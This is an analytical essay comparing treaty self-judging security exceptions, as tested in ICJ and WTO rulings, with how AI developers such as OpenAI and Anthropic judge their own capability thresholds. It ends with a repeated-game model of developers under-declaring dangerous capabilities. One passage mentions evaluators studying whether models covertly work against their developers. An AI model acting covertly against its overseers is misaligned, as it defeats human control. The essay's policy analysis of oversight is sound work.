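# States and AI developers as judges of their own obligations: how far the comparison holds for capability thresholds

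## Self-judging clauses and capability thresholds explained

A self-judging clause is a treaty provision that lets a state decide for itself whether the clause's conditions hold. Governments mostly use such clauses to protect national security, and they typically let a state take measures "which it considers necessary". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability in an AI model at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt development. AI developers describe these levels in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The developer runs the tests and interprets the results, so it too judges its own obligations.

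Trade diplomats wrote the best-known self-judging clause in the 1940s, while AI developers published the first safety frameworks only in 2023. How far lessons from the older practice apply to the newer one depends on how alike the two are, and they are less alike than they first appear.

### How a state judges its own exception

The standard example of a self-judging clause is Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a founding text of today's World Trade Organization. GATT members accept limits on tariffs, import bans and discrimination between trading partners, but the article lets each member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". This exception covers only dealings in nuclear materials, dealings in arms and military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations.

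The words "it considers" change the question that a panel of trade judges must answer. Suppose a state bans steel imports from a neighbour and defends the ban on security grounds. If the treaty exempted any action "necessary" for security, the neighbour could produce figures showing that the state already makes more steel than its army could use, and the panel could find the ban unnecessary. Under the actual wording, the panel must decide whether the state considers the ban necessary. The steel figures then matter only as evidence that the state may not believe its own argument. Courts have claimed a limited power to test that belief, called good-faith review. They ask whether the state used its discretion honestly and plausibly, not whether its decision was correct.

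A clause is explicitly self-judging when it includes a phrase such as "it considers", "in the state's opinion" or "if the state determines". Governments have also claimed that clauses without such a phrase are implicitly self-judging, arguing that a state's security is by nature something only that state can judge. The 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Nicaragua, for instance, exempts measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests without specifying who decides. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, reject implicit self-judgment as a general matter. They argue that states that sign a treaty have chosen cooperation as the rule, so a state that claims a right to depart from it unilaterally needs clear wording to support that claim.

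Schill and Briese define a self-judging clause as one that gives a state discretion to opt out of an international obligation and lets it assess the grounds for doing so primarily from its own point of view. They add that the label is too strong, since some outside review may remain. These clauses are meant to make cooperation possible with governments that would never accept an unconditional obligation but may accept one they can opt out of to protect their most important interests. The danger is that a government later opts out more freely than the other parties expected when they agreed to the clause.

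Auto-interpretation is broader than self-judging clauses. It occurs whenever a party interprets its own obligations and no one else has authority to settle their meaning. If no court has jurisdiction over a treaty, each government interprets its own duties, however they are worded. A self-judging clause is a drafting choice, and it can appear in a treaty that does have a court, so a state that relies on the words "it considers" may still have to answer to judges. AI developers are closer to a state that has a strictly worded duty but no outside body with authority to say what the duty means.

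### How a developer judges its own threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical, and each threshold is the condition in an if-then rule.

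In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI says a model might do so by automating either entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls of a set standard in place during development, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. It must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model internally on a large scale.

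A model also reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that, equipped with tools and without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI is then to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which is a much harsher consequence than at High.

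These definitions leave plenty to interpret, such as how many systems are "many" and how well defended a target must be to count as hardened. The developer has to settle such questions for each model to make a threshold determination, which is its decision that the model has, has not, or may have crossed a threshold.

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. Each has a score, set in advance, that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, which weighs the scores together with all other available evidence, an approach OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, which may include outside testing. If it decides the model has not crossed the threshold, it may recommend no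 further action. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In doubtful cases, the advisory group also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, since superseded, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the determination. If they decided to deploy, they first had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board. At both companies, then, the people who decided worked for the developer.

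Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The company has announced changes but appears not to have replaced it by the start of December 2026. In May 2026 it published a companion document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the announcement (OpenAI, 2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Safety* news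 page, as it stood on 10 November, listed no new framework among its entries since 7 October. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave roles to the same advisory group and board committee, but in looser terms, saying that the company's determinations on whether its protections suffice "may be reviewed" with the group.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), applying the wording quoted above. In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

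### The comparison, term by term

| | State under a self-judging clause | Developer under a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A treaty duty that already binds the state | A commitment of the company's own making, due once a model crosses the threshold |
| Decision-maker | The government | Company executives, with an internal advisory group at OpenAI |
| Counterparty | The other parties to the treaty, who made promises in return | None in the framework itself |
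| Text | The parties negotiate it, and no party can change it alone | The company writes it and can rewrite it |
| Reviewer | A court or panel, if one has jurisdiction | A board committee, and outsiders whom the company admits |

The comparison holds well enough for decision-makers, because in both cases the party that decides is the one with the most to gain from a lenient finding. The texts differ, though, because OpenAI's definition of Critical has no equivalent of "it considers". The definition concerns what the model can do, which is a question of fact, so it resembles the 1956 treaty's "necessary" more than it resembles Article XXI(b). A developer has the last word only by auto-interpretation, because nobody else has authority to apply the definition. As long as that remains true, stricter drafting would do little to restrain the developer. If a legislature gave a court or regulator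 power to apply these thresholds, the existing wording would leave the developer less room than Article XXI(b) leaves a state.

The framework's openly self-judging language appears in its provisions on outside checks. OpenAI will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and then only when such an evaluation is available and feasible. The company thus states the threshold itself in objective terms but keeps discretion over who else can examine the evidence.

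A developer's framework has no counterparty, which probably matters more than any difference in wording. When a state restricts trade under Article XXI(b), the exporting state loses something it bargained for, so it has a motive and legal standing to complain. OpenAI writes that it wants the public, governments and other developers to be able to trust its adherence to its framework, but none of them signed it or promised anything in exchange. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties on developers, which gives public authorities a stake they lacked when OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework.

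In November 2026, OpenAI admitted its first group of "embedded assessors", which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, is to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Critics also find the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen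 the arrangement.

### An exception and a trigger

The most fundamental difference is that Article XXI(b) is a self-judged exception, while a capability threshold is a self-judged trigger. A state already has an obligation under the treaty and can exempt itself by judging that its security requires it. A developer below a threshold has no such obligation until it judges that its model is dangerous enough.

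The treaty binds a state until the state claims the exception, whereas a developer's stronger duties apply only after it finds that a model has reached the threshold. A state that wants to escape its obligation therefore has to claim the exception in front of others, while a developer can avoid the stronger duties by making no finding.

The state's act is also hard to hide, even if the state holds back its legal justification until a dispute arises. An import ban stops ships and costs exporters money, and the government on the other side soon asks for a reason. After a finding of "not crossed", however, training continues as before, and an outsider watching the company cannot tell whether the advisory group judged the evidence carefully, judged it carelessly, or never received it.

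Publication fills part of this gap. OpenAI has committed to publishing its capability evaluations in each category for major deployments, along with its reasons for deploying, although it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Outside researchers can also test a model once it is on the market. It is unclear whether the commitment to publish covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the framework applies to some of them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The framework gives the public no such right, so people outside the company may never learn that OpenAI found an internal model had not crossed a threshold.

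Tests also support negative findings less well than positive ones, though a negative finding burdens the developer least. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, the test has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right tools and prompts to bring the ability out. OpenAI accepts this point and treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

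A developer that cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as over the threshold without finding that it is. OpenAI did roughly this on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an unreleased model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason to apply the obligation in that case, but Version 2 contains no general rule requiring this. If a model stays below the preset scores on the automated tests, the advisory group "may conclude" that it lacks High or Critical capability and investigate no further.

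Once a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its position becomes more like that of a state. At the High threshold, it must withhold the model from release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it meets that obligation by its own finding that they do. Outsiders notice this finding because the developer then releases a product. The law of self-judged exceptions is therefore a closer parallel to the judgment about safeguards than to the judgment about whether the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI made both judgments about Astra in a single post on 1 September, finding that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

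## What courts have done when states judge their own exceptions

A government that invokes a security exception in court usually asks the judges only to note that it has done so. If judges agreed, a self-judging clause would give the state the last word even under a treaty that has a court. In the main rulings since 1986, judges have refused, although they sometimes went on to check very little.

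The earliest of these rulings, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), concerned a clause without self-judging words. Nicaragua sued over the mining of its harbours and an American trade embargo, among other things, and relied partly on the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to decide whether the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests covered these acts. The Court compared the exception with Article XXI(b) of the GATT, which was eight years old when the two governments signed their treaty and contained the words "it considers". The treaty left those words out, so the Court held that necessity was not "purely a question for the subjective judgment of the party". It found that neither the mining nor the embargo had been necessary.

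Arbitrators hearing foreign investors' claims against Argentina after its 2001–2002 financial crisis also held that they could review a state's use of a similarly worded clause. In response to *Nicaragua*, the United States began routinely writing "it considers" into its investment treaties. It was still unclear how much protection the words would give. Because the Court had contrasted them with a clause it could review, a government could argue that no court or tribunal could review a state's decision to rely on them.

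### A lawful refusal without lawful reasons

France made roughly that argument in 2008. Bernard Borrel, a Frenchman working at Djibouti's Ministry of Justice, had died in Djibouti in 1995. Djibouti's authorities concluded that he had killed himself, while a French investigation pointed towards senior Djiboutian officials. Djibouti later reopened its own inquiry and, in November 2004, asked France for its 35-volume case file. A 1986 convention obliged each country to give the other "the widest measure" of help in criminal cases. But Article 2(c) lets a state refuse if it "considers that execution of the request is likely to prejudice" its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

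French law leaves such decisions to the investigating judge, in this case Sophie Clément. She refused the request in February 2005, in an internal document that Djibouti did not see. In June the French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request".

In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), France argued before the International Court of Justice that it had exclusive discretion in applying Article 2(c). Djibouti accepted that the discretion was wide but said that France still had to act reasonably and in good faith. The Court agreed with Djibouti on the principle. It held that a state in France's position has "a very considerable discretion" but must use it in keeping with the general duty to perform treaties in good faith. France therefore had to show that its reasons for refusing were among those that Article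 2 allows. The convention also required the decision to be made by someone with authority under French law. The Court did not ask whether handing over the file would in fact harm France, or how badly.

France passed this test. Judge Clément had written that sending the file would indirectly give French intelligence documents to a foreign political authority and would compromise the security of French agents. The Court held that these reasons fell within Article 2(c), so France had not breached its duty to assist. It noted that she had not explained why France could not send part of the file with the sensitive pages removed. France's lawyers explained this only during the lawsuit, when they said that information from some 25 intelligence notes ran through the whole file. The Court did not hold the late explanation against France. It added that it could not have ordered a redacted version in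 any case, because it did not know what the file contained. This also meant that it could assess France's reasons but could not check the facts behind them.

The International Court of Justice ruled unanimously against France on a separate point. Article 17 of the convention requires a state to give reasons for any refusal, and the ambassador's letter gave none. France said that it had sent an earlier letter citing Article 2(c), but Djibouti denied receiving it and France could not prove that it had sent it. The Court held that merely citing the article would not have been enough anyway, and that "some brief further explanation was called for". It said that an explanation lets the refusing state show that it is acting in good faith and lets the other state see whether a narrower request might succeed. France could not repair the omission by disclosing its reasons during the litigation.

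Losing this point had little consequence for France. The Court treated the two articles as independent duties, so France's failure to give reasons did not invalidate its refusal. Djibouti's only remedy was the Court's declaration that France had broken Article 17.

In *Declaration of Judge Keith*, Keith (2008) agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had examined too little. He pointed out that the sensitive documents came to about 50 pages out of 35 volumes. A month before the refusal, the French defence minister had written that he did not oppose handing over part of the file. The lawyer who told the Court that there were secrets throughout the file admitted that he had not seen the notes. Judge Clément also appeared to have relied on grievances unrelated to security, such as a Djiboutian official's failure to answer a summons.

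Keith would have asked whether France had used its power under the convention for its intended purpose and had ignored irrelevant matters. He thought the Court could do this without weighing France's security interests. France would have failed the test and would still have owed Djibouti a proper decision on its request.

Good-faith review can therefore mean different things. The majority checked that the stated reasons were of a permitted kind, while Keith wanted to check how the state had reached its decision. A year later, Schill and Briese took a position closer to Keith's. They argue that a self-judging clause leaves a court's jurisdiction intact and changes only how strictly the court reviews the state's decision. For the standard of review, they look to how domestic courts control government agencies that have discretion. Those courts mainly enforce procedural limits and do not replace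 the agency's judgment with their own.

### Three steps in the Russian transit case

Article XXI went without an authoritative interpretation for over seventy years. Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Russia later restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine challenged the restrictions at the WTO in 2016.

Russia did not try to show that the restrictions complied with trade rules. It claimed "sole discretion" to decide what its essential security interests were and what their protection required, and it said that the panel could only recognise that Russia had invoked the article. The United States, which took part as a third party, agreed that the matter was not for judges to decide. Ukraine replied that the drafters would have had no reason to list three kinds of circumstances in which a state may use the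 exception if a state could use it whenever it liked.

The WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) begins by examining what the words "which it considers" cover in the GATT's security exception. They might apply only to "necessary", or also to the state's choice of its "essential security interests". On the widest reading, they would cover the listed circumstances too, so a state could decide for itself whether it was in an emergency. The panel rejected that reading because the list is meant to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if each state decided whether the listed circumstances existed. A member's trade obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member".

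The panel therefore first decides for itself, on an objective basis, whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations and whether the state acted while it lasted. The WTO panel took an emergency to mean armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political and economic disputes do not qualify unless they also give rise to defence, military or public order interests. The panel found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine easily qualified.

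A state must also name its security interest in good faith. It may largely decide what its essential security interests are, but it may not relabel a trade interest as one of them to escape its obligations. It has to describe the interest well enough for a panel to see that it is genuine. Russia had described the emergency mostly by allusion. According to the Canadian Bar Association, the panel still found this "minimally satisfactory", having placed the situation very close to the "hard core" of war.

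The last step tests whether the measure is linked to the interest. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) read the ruling as letting the state alone decide whether a measure is necessary, provided it acts in good faith. Good faith here means that the measure must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting the interest. The panel did not ask whether Russia needed the restrictions or whether milder ones would have been enough. Russia passed this step too and won the case.

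Ukraine had asked the panel to apply a stricter test and consider whether Russia could reasonably have concluded that the restrictions were necessary. It argued that Russia had adopted the main decree because a trade agreement between Ukraine and the European Union was taking effect. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a scholarly critique of the ruling, likewise finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and argues that these cast doubt on Russia's good faith. If so, the outcome exposes a weakness in the plausibility test. A measure that plausibly protects a state against a hostile neighbour can also punish that neighbour for signing a trade deal, and it will pass the test whichever motive came first. The critique leaves open whether a panel would demand more of a state whose dispute was further from war.

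### When states have lost

Saudi Arabia was the first state to fail the plausibility step. It cut all relations with Qatar in June 2017. WITA (2020), a Washington trade association, recounts that the Qatari company beIN held exclusive rights to broadcast many sports events in the region and found a Saudi company using its material without permission. The Qatari company could not hire Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities brought no criminal case against the pirate channel, beoutQ. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had broken the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception worded like the GATT's.

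The WTO panel report *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the test from the Russian case. The panel accepted that the break with Qatar was an emergency in international relations and that Saudi Arabia had a genuine security interest, so the outcome depended on the two measures.

Preventing beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausible as a security measure, because Saudi Arabia had a general policy of ending all interaction with Qatari nationals, and a Saudi lawyer acting for a Qatari company would have breached it. But Saudi prosecutors could have charged the people behind beoutQ without anyone in the country having to deal with beIN or any other Qatari. The panel therefore saw no connection between the policy and the failure to prosecute, and the exception did not cover that failure. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *WTO: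 Panel Report on sports piracy in Saudi Arabia* notes that, on the evidence, individuals or entities under Saudi jurisdiction appeared to be running the channel.

The panel reached this result by taking Saudi Arabia's own account of its policy and asking whether each measure followed from it. It used no secret intelligence and took no view on who was right in the Gulf dispute. An outsider who knows far less than the government can apply the same test if the government has given an account specific enough to compare with what it did.

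The United States then lost a series of cases at the first step. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint. The United States based its defence largely on a worldwide glut of both metals and its effect on American producers. On 9 December 2022 the panels ruled that this was not a war or other emergency in international relations. Twelve days later another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", introduced in response to China's curbs on the territory's autonomy. That panel took the concerns about Hong Kong seriously but did not think relations had deteriorated enough to amount to an emergency.

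The United States lost these cases because it did not meet the objective conditions, so none of the panels had to decide whether it honestly considered its measures necessary. Across the WTO rulings, claims have failed on such conditions more often than on good faith. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber capability threshold in factual terms, so a reviewer with power to apply that definition would be making the same kind of objective check, which is less deferential than a review of good faith.

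### How states have resisted review

Most of these defeats have had no legal effect. A panel's report binds the parties once the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020, six weeks after the panel published its report (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). The United States appealed the 2022 reports in January 2023. Of the panel rulings described here, only the one in Russia's favour became binding.

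The United States also rejects the principle. It called the Russian ruling "seriously flawed" even though the invoking state had won, because it objected to any review at all. After the 2022 reports, it repeated that WTO panels should not review questions of national security and said it would not remove the metal tariffs because of the reports. The rulings did not change what the United States did, but they may still have had some influence, since they give other governments and later panels arguments to use.

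States have also resisted review through the way they draft treaties. The 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru adds a footnote to an ordinary self-judging exception. Under the footnote, if a party invokes the exception in an arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". American agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea have similar footnotes, as does the 2014 agreement between Australia and South Korea. India's 2018 investment treaty with Belarus achieves the same result through an annex that makes a state's decision to invoke the security exception "non-justiciable", even where an investor is claiming only compensation.

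The American footnotes began to appear shortly after arbitrators rejected Argentina's claims to judge its own case, and appear to be a response to those rulings. On their face, they let a tribunal check only whether the state has invoked the exception. It is debatable whether a claim made in plain bad faith would succeed, because the duty of good faith applies to treaties generally and the footnotes do not expressly exclude it. Some governments have instead written a ban on arbitrary use into the exception itself, which comes close to codifying good-faith review.

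### Four conditions for review

Judges could review self-judged exceptions in these cases because four conditions were met. A safety framework on its own meets none of the first three and at most part of the fourth.

No international court can hear a case against a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. France consented by letter to the case Djibouti brought against it, but only for the claims in Djibouti's application, so the International Court of Justice refused to consider French arrest warrants that the application had not mentioned. WTO members accept panels in advance when they join. Under the GATT rules in force before 1989, the government complained against could block a panel or narrow its task. When Nicaragua challenged the American embargo under the GATT in the 1980s, the panel had no mandate to examine whether the United States had validly invoked Article XXI. The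 International Court of Justice did rule on the embargo that decade, under the 1956 treaty.

A state's consent to a court's jurisdiction is weakest when the state itself decides what that consent covers. In 1946 the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction except over domestic matters "as determined by the United States", and other governments copied the formula. A state that is sued may invoke the claimant's own reservations, and Bulgaria did so after the United States sued it over an airliner that Bulgarian forces had shot down in 1955. The United States first argued that nobody could honestly call the incident a domestic matter. In 1960 it dropped the case, saying that such a determination barred the Court from acting even if it was arbitrary. This kept the reservation available for its own use. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's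 jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way.

**The opponent had to be entitled to sue.** It needed a legal right that the decision affected and access to the court. In the piracy case, beIN suffered the loss, but companies cannot sue at the WTO, so its complaint reached a panel only because Qatar adopted it. The opponent also had to be persistent. Djibouti never wrote back to ask why France had refused, and Judge Keith would have denied it any further remedy for that reason.

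A state invoking an exception could not rewrite the text alone. Russia and the United States both wanted Article XXI to let each state decide for itself whether the exception applied, but neither could amend it alone, so they had to argue for that reading before a panel that disagreed. The newer, stronger clauses also required the other party's consent. The United States needed Peru's signature for its footnote, and India needed Bangladesh to agree to a joint note in 2017 before it could attach its reading to an investment treaty already in force. If either government could have changed the wording by itself once a dispute had begun, a ruling against it would have lasted only until it revised the text.

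Good-faith review compares what a party did with the reasons it gave. The 1986 convention required France to state its reasons. Article XXI contains no such duty, and its first paragraph even lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its security. The panel in the Russian case nonetheless derived a modest duty to explain from good faith. Keith adds that having to write reasons disciplines the official who makes the decision, before any court is involved. But reasons help a reviewer only if they are specific. Saudi Arabia failed on one measure because its actions contradicted a specific stated policy, whereas Russia, which was close to open war with its neighbour, only had to allude to its reasons.

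## Whether reciprocity and repeated dealings restrain developers as they restrain states

Governments keep many treaty promises that no court can enforce. For decades GATT members seldom invoked the security exception, although no panel had settled what it allowed. Theorists attribute such restraint to repeated dealings with the same partners, who can respond when a government stretches an exception. If AI developers restrain each other in the same way, it matters less that no court reviews their threshold determinations.

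### How states restrain each other without a court

In *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986), the political scientist Robert Keohane describes reciprocity as a roughly equal exchange in which each side's actions depend on the other's earlier actions. It can be specific, as when two governments trade matching concessions, or diffuse, as when members of a group follow its standards because they expect the others to. A government that bans a neighbour's steel on thin security grounds risks both kinds of response. The neighbour may ban the first government's grain in return, and a third government may later use the same argument against the first government's exporters.

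Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, adds reputation as a restraint in *How International Law Works* (2008). Governments use a state's past conduct to predict whether it will keep its next promise, and a state they distrust has to offer more to get the same agreement. Even governments that lost nothing by a breach can therefore penalize the state. But a state's reputation suffers only if others learn what it did and conclude that it broke its word. A self-judging clause makes that conclusion harder to draw, since the state can say it used a right the treaty gave it.

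*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) explains why governments write such exits. Leaders who sign a trade agreement cannot foresee how hard domestic industries will later press them for protection. Without an exit, one bad year could destroy the agreement, but if governments could use the exit without consequence, they would do so whenever it suited them. The paper concludes that a government using an escape clause must give something up, for instance by compensating the other parties. The sacrifice has to be large enough to discourage casual use, but small enough that a government under heavy pressure would rather make it than abandon the agreement.

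Article XXI places no such burden on a government that invokes it, so any burden has to come from the other members' reactions. Governments relied on security exceptions only occasionally before 2017, but much more often afterwards. The American metal tariffs of 2018 alone drew complaints from nine WTO members.

In June 2018, before any ruling on those tariffs, the European Union put extra duties on about €2.8 billion of American goods, including bourbon and motorcycles. Under a settlement three years later, the United States let in a quota of European metal free of the extra duty, and the European Union suspended its own duties. The United States restored the full tariffs in 2025. Retaliation seems to have helped produce a compromise that lasted a few years, but it did not make the United States give up the claim that its security was at stake.

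### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists model such dealings as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two developers each have to decide, with every new generation of models, whether to make their threshold determinations honestly. An honest developer that finds a threshold crossed has to pay for safeguards and perhaps hold the model back. A developer that under-declares, by finding "not crossed" when its evidence points the other way, saves the expense and reaches the market sooner. The model uses five symbols:

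- **T** (temptation) is what a developer gets in one round if it under-declares while its rival is honest.
- **R** (reward) is what each gets in a round if both are honest.
- **P** (punishment) is what each gets in a round if both under-declare.
- **δ** (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff in the next round counts today.
- **q** is the probability, in each round, that the rival detects under-declaration.

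T is larger than R, so each developer would gain by cheating once, but R is larger than P, so both do better when both are honest than when both cheat. An honest developer whose rival cheats does worst of all, though its payoff does not affect whether cheating is worthwhile. Each developer stays honest until it detects cheating and then under-declares for ever.

A developer that cheats for one round gains T − R. With probability q its rival finds out, and from the next round on the cheat gets P instead of R. Losing R − P in every future round is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today, because δ + δ² + δ³ and so on add up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if q times this loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the usual form of the condition:

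δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cheating gains 2 points immediately and risks 2 points in every later round. When δ is 0.9, the future loss is worth 18 points today, so a detection probability q of 2/18, or 0.11, is enough to deter a developer from cheating. When δ is 0.6, the same loss is worth only 3 points today, and q must be at least 0.67. When δ is 0.5, detection must be certain, and below 0.5 even certain detection does not deter cheating. These figures assume permanent punishment, the harshest response in the model, so q would have to be higher if a rival punished for only a limited time.

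A low δ can reflect impatience or a high chance that the game will end, after which nobody can punish cheating. Frontier developers release models every few months, so impatience alone should reduce the value of the next round only slightly. The hope of a lasting lead could reduce it much more. If a developer with a δ of 0.9 comes to believe that each round has a one-in-three chance of settling the race permanently, its effective δ falls to 0.6, and the probability of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 0.11 to 0.67. Developers have reason to think this way because they believe they may soon automate AI research, and whoever does that first might pull so far ahead that its rivals' response no longer matters. A lead won by cheating would also raise T.

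Developers differ most from states in how likely others are to detect a breach. Other states are almost certain to detect a tariff, since their exporters feel it immediately. Rival developers have almost no chance of detecting an unpublished finding that an internal model has not crossed a threshold. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it, and they have the skill and the motive to do it well. They would still have to show that the developer should have known about any capability they found, because the model may have gained it from tools or prompts that did not exist when the developer tested it.

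Mistaken accusations make cheating harder to deter. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance in each round of mistaking an honest developer for a cheat. Cooperation then breaks down by accident after twenty rounds on average, so a developer that cheats has less future cooperation to lose. Cheating also raises the chance of a breakdown from 5 per cent to q, rather than from zero. With the same payoffs, the required q rises from 0.11 to 0.21 when δ is 0.9, and from 0.67 to 0.77 when δ is 0.6. Rivals could forgive a first offence to avoid accidental breakdowns, but that would also weaken the deterrent to cheating.

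Governments can unintentionally give developers more reason not to find dangerous capabilities if evidence of them can lead to a product being taken off the market. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after concluding that it had similar capabilities.

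### Who bears the harm

The numbers above depend on the assumption that a developer loses a good deal when its rival stops being honest. This is often realistic for states, because a country that closes its market hurts the exporters of the country it is punishing. A developer that fails to declare that its model has crossed a threshold mainly endangers people outside the industry, such as patients in a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. Its rival loses some customers to a product that came out early. If the rival retaliates by weakening its own safeguards, the first developer also loses some customers, and the public faces a second dangerous model.

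This changes the calculation as well as the ethics. Suppose that mutual under-declaration harms each developer only slightly, so that P is 2.5 instead of 1. With δ at 0.9, the required detection probability q rises from 0.11 to 0.44. With δ at 0.6, even certain detection would not deter a developer from under-declaring. The condition omits the harm to outsiders because neither developer bears it. Two developers could also settle into a stable pattern in which both under-declare their thresholds and find the result tolerable.

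Human rights treaties have a similar weakness, since a government cannot deter another from torturing prisoners by threatening to torture its own. Governments that care about such treaties use publicity, aid and sanctions instead. Developers would likewise need a punishment that hurts the cheat without harming the public. A rival could publish its test results, recruit the cheat's unhappy researchers or complain to a regulator. It would have some reason to do so, since a disaster at one company could turn voters and legislators against all of them. With several developers at the frontier, though, each might prefer to leave the expense and conflict to another.

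Customers and employees can also punish a company without weakening anyone's safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, includes his later account of how this works in recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

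Reputation works here much as Guzman describes, although the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits. The blogger also suspects that some candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. More fundamentally, candidates can reward only what they can see. They can compare published policies and research programmes, but they have little way to tell whether a company judged a borderline test result honestly.

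### What developers have promised about competitors

Both leading developers address competitors' conduct in their safety frameworks. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a model could increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

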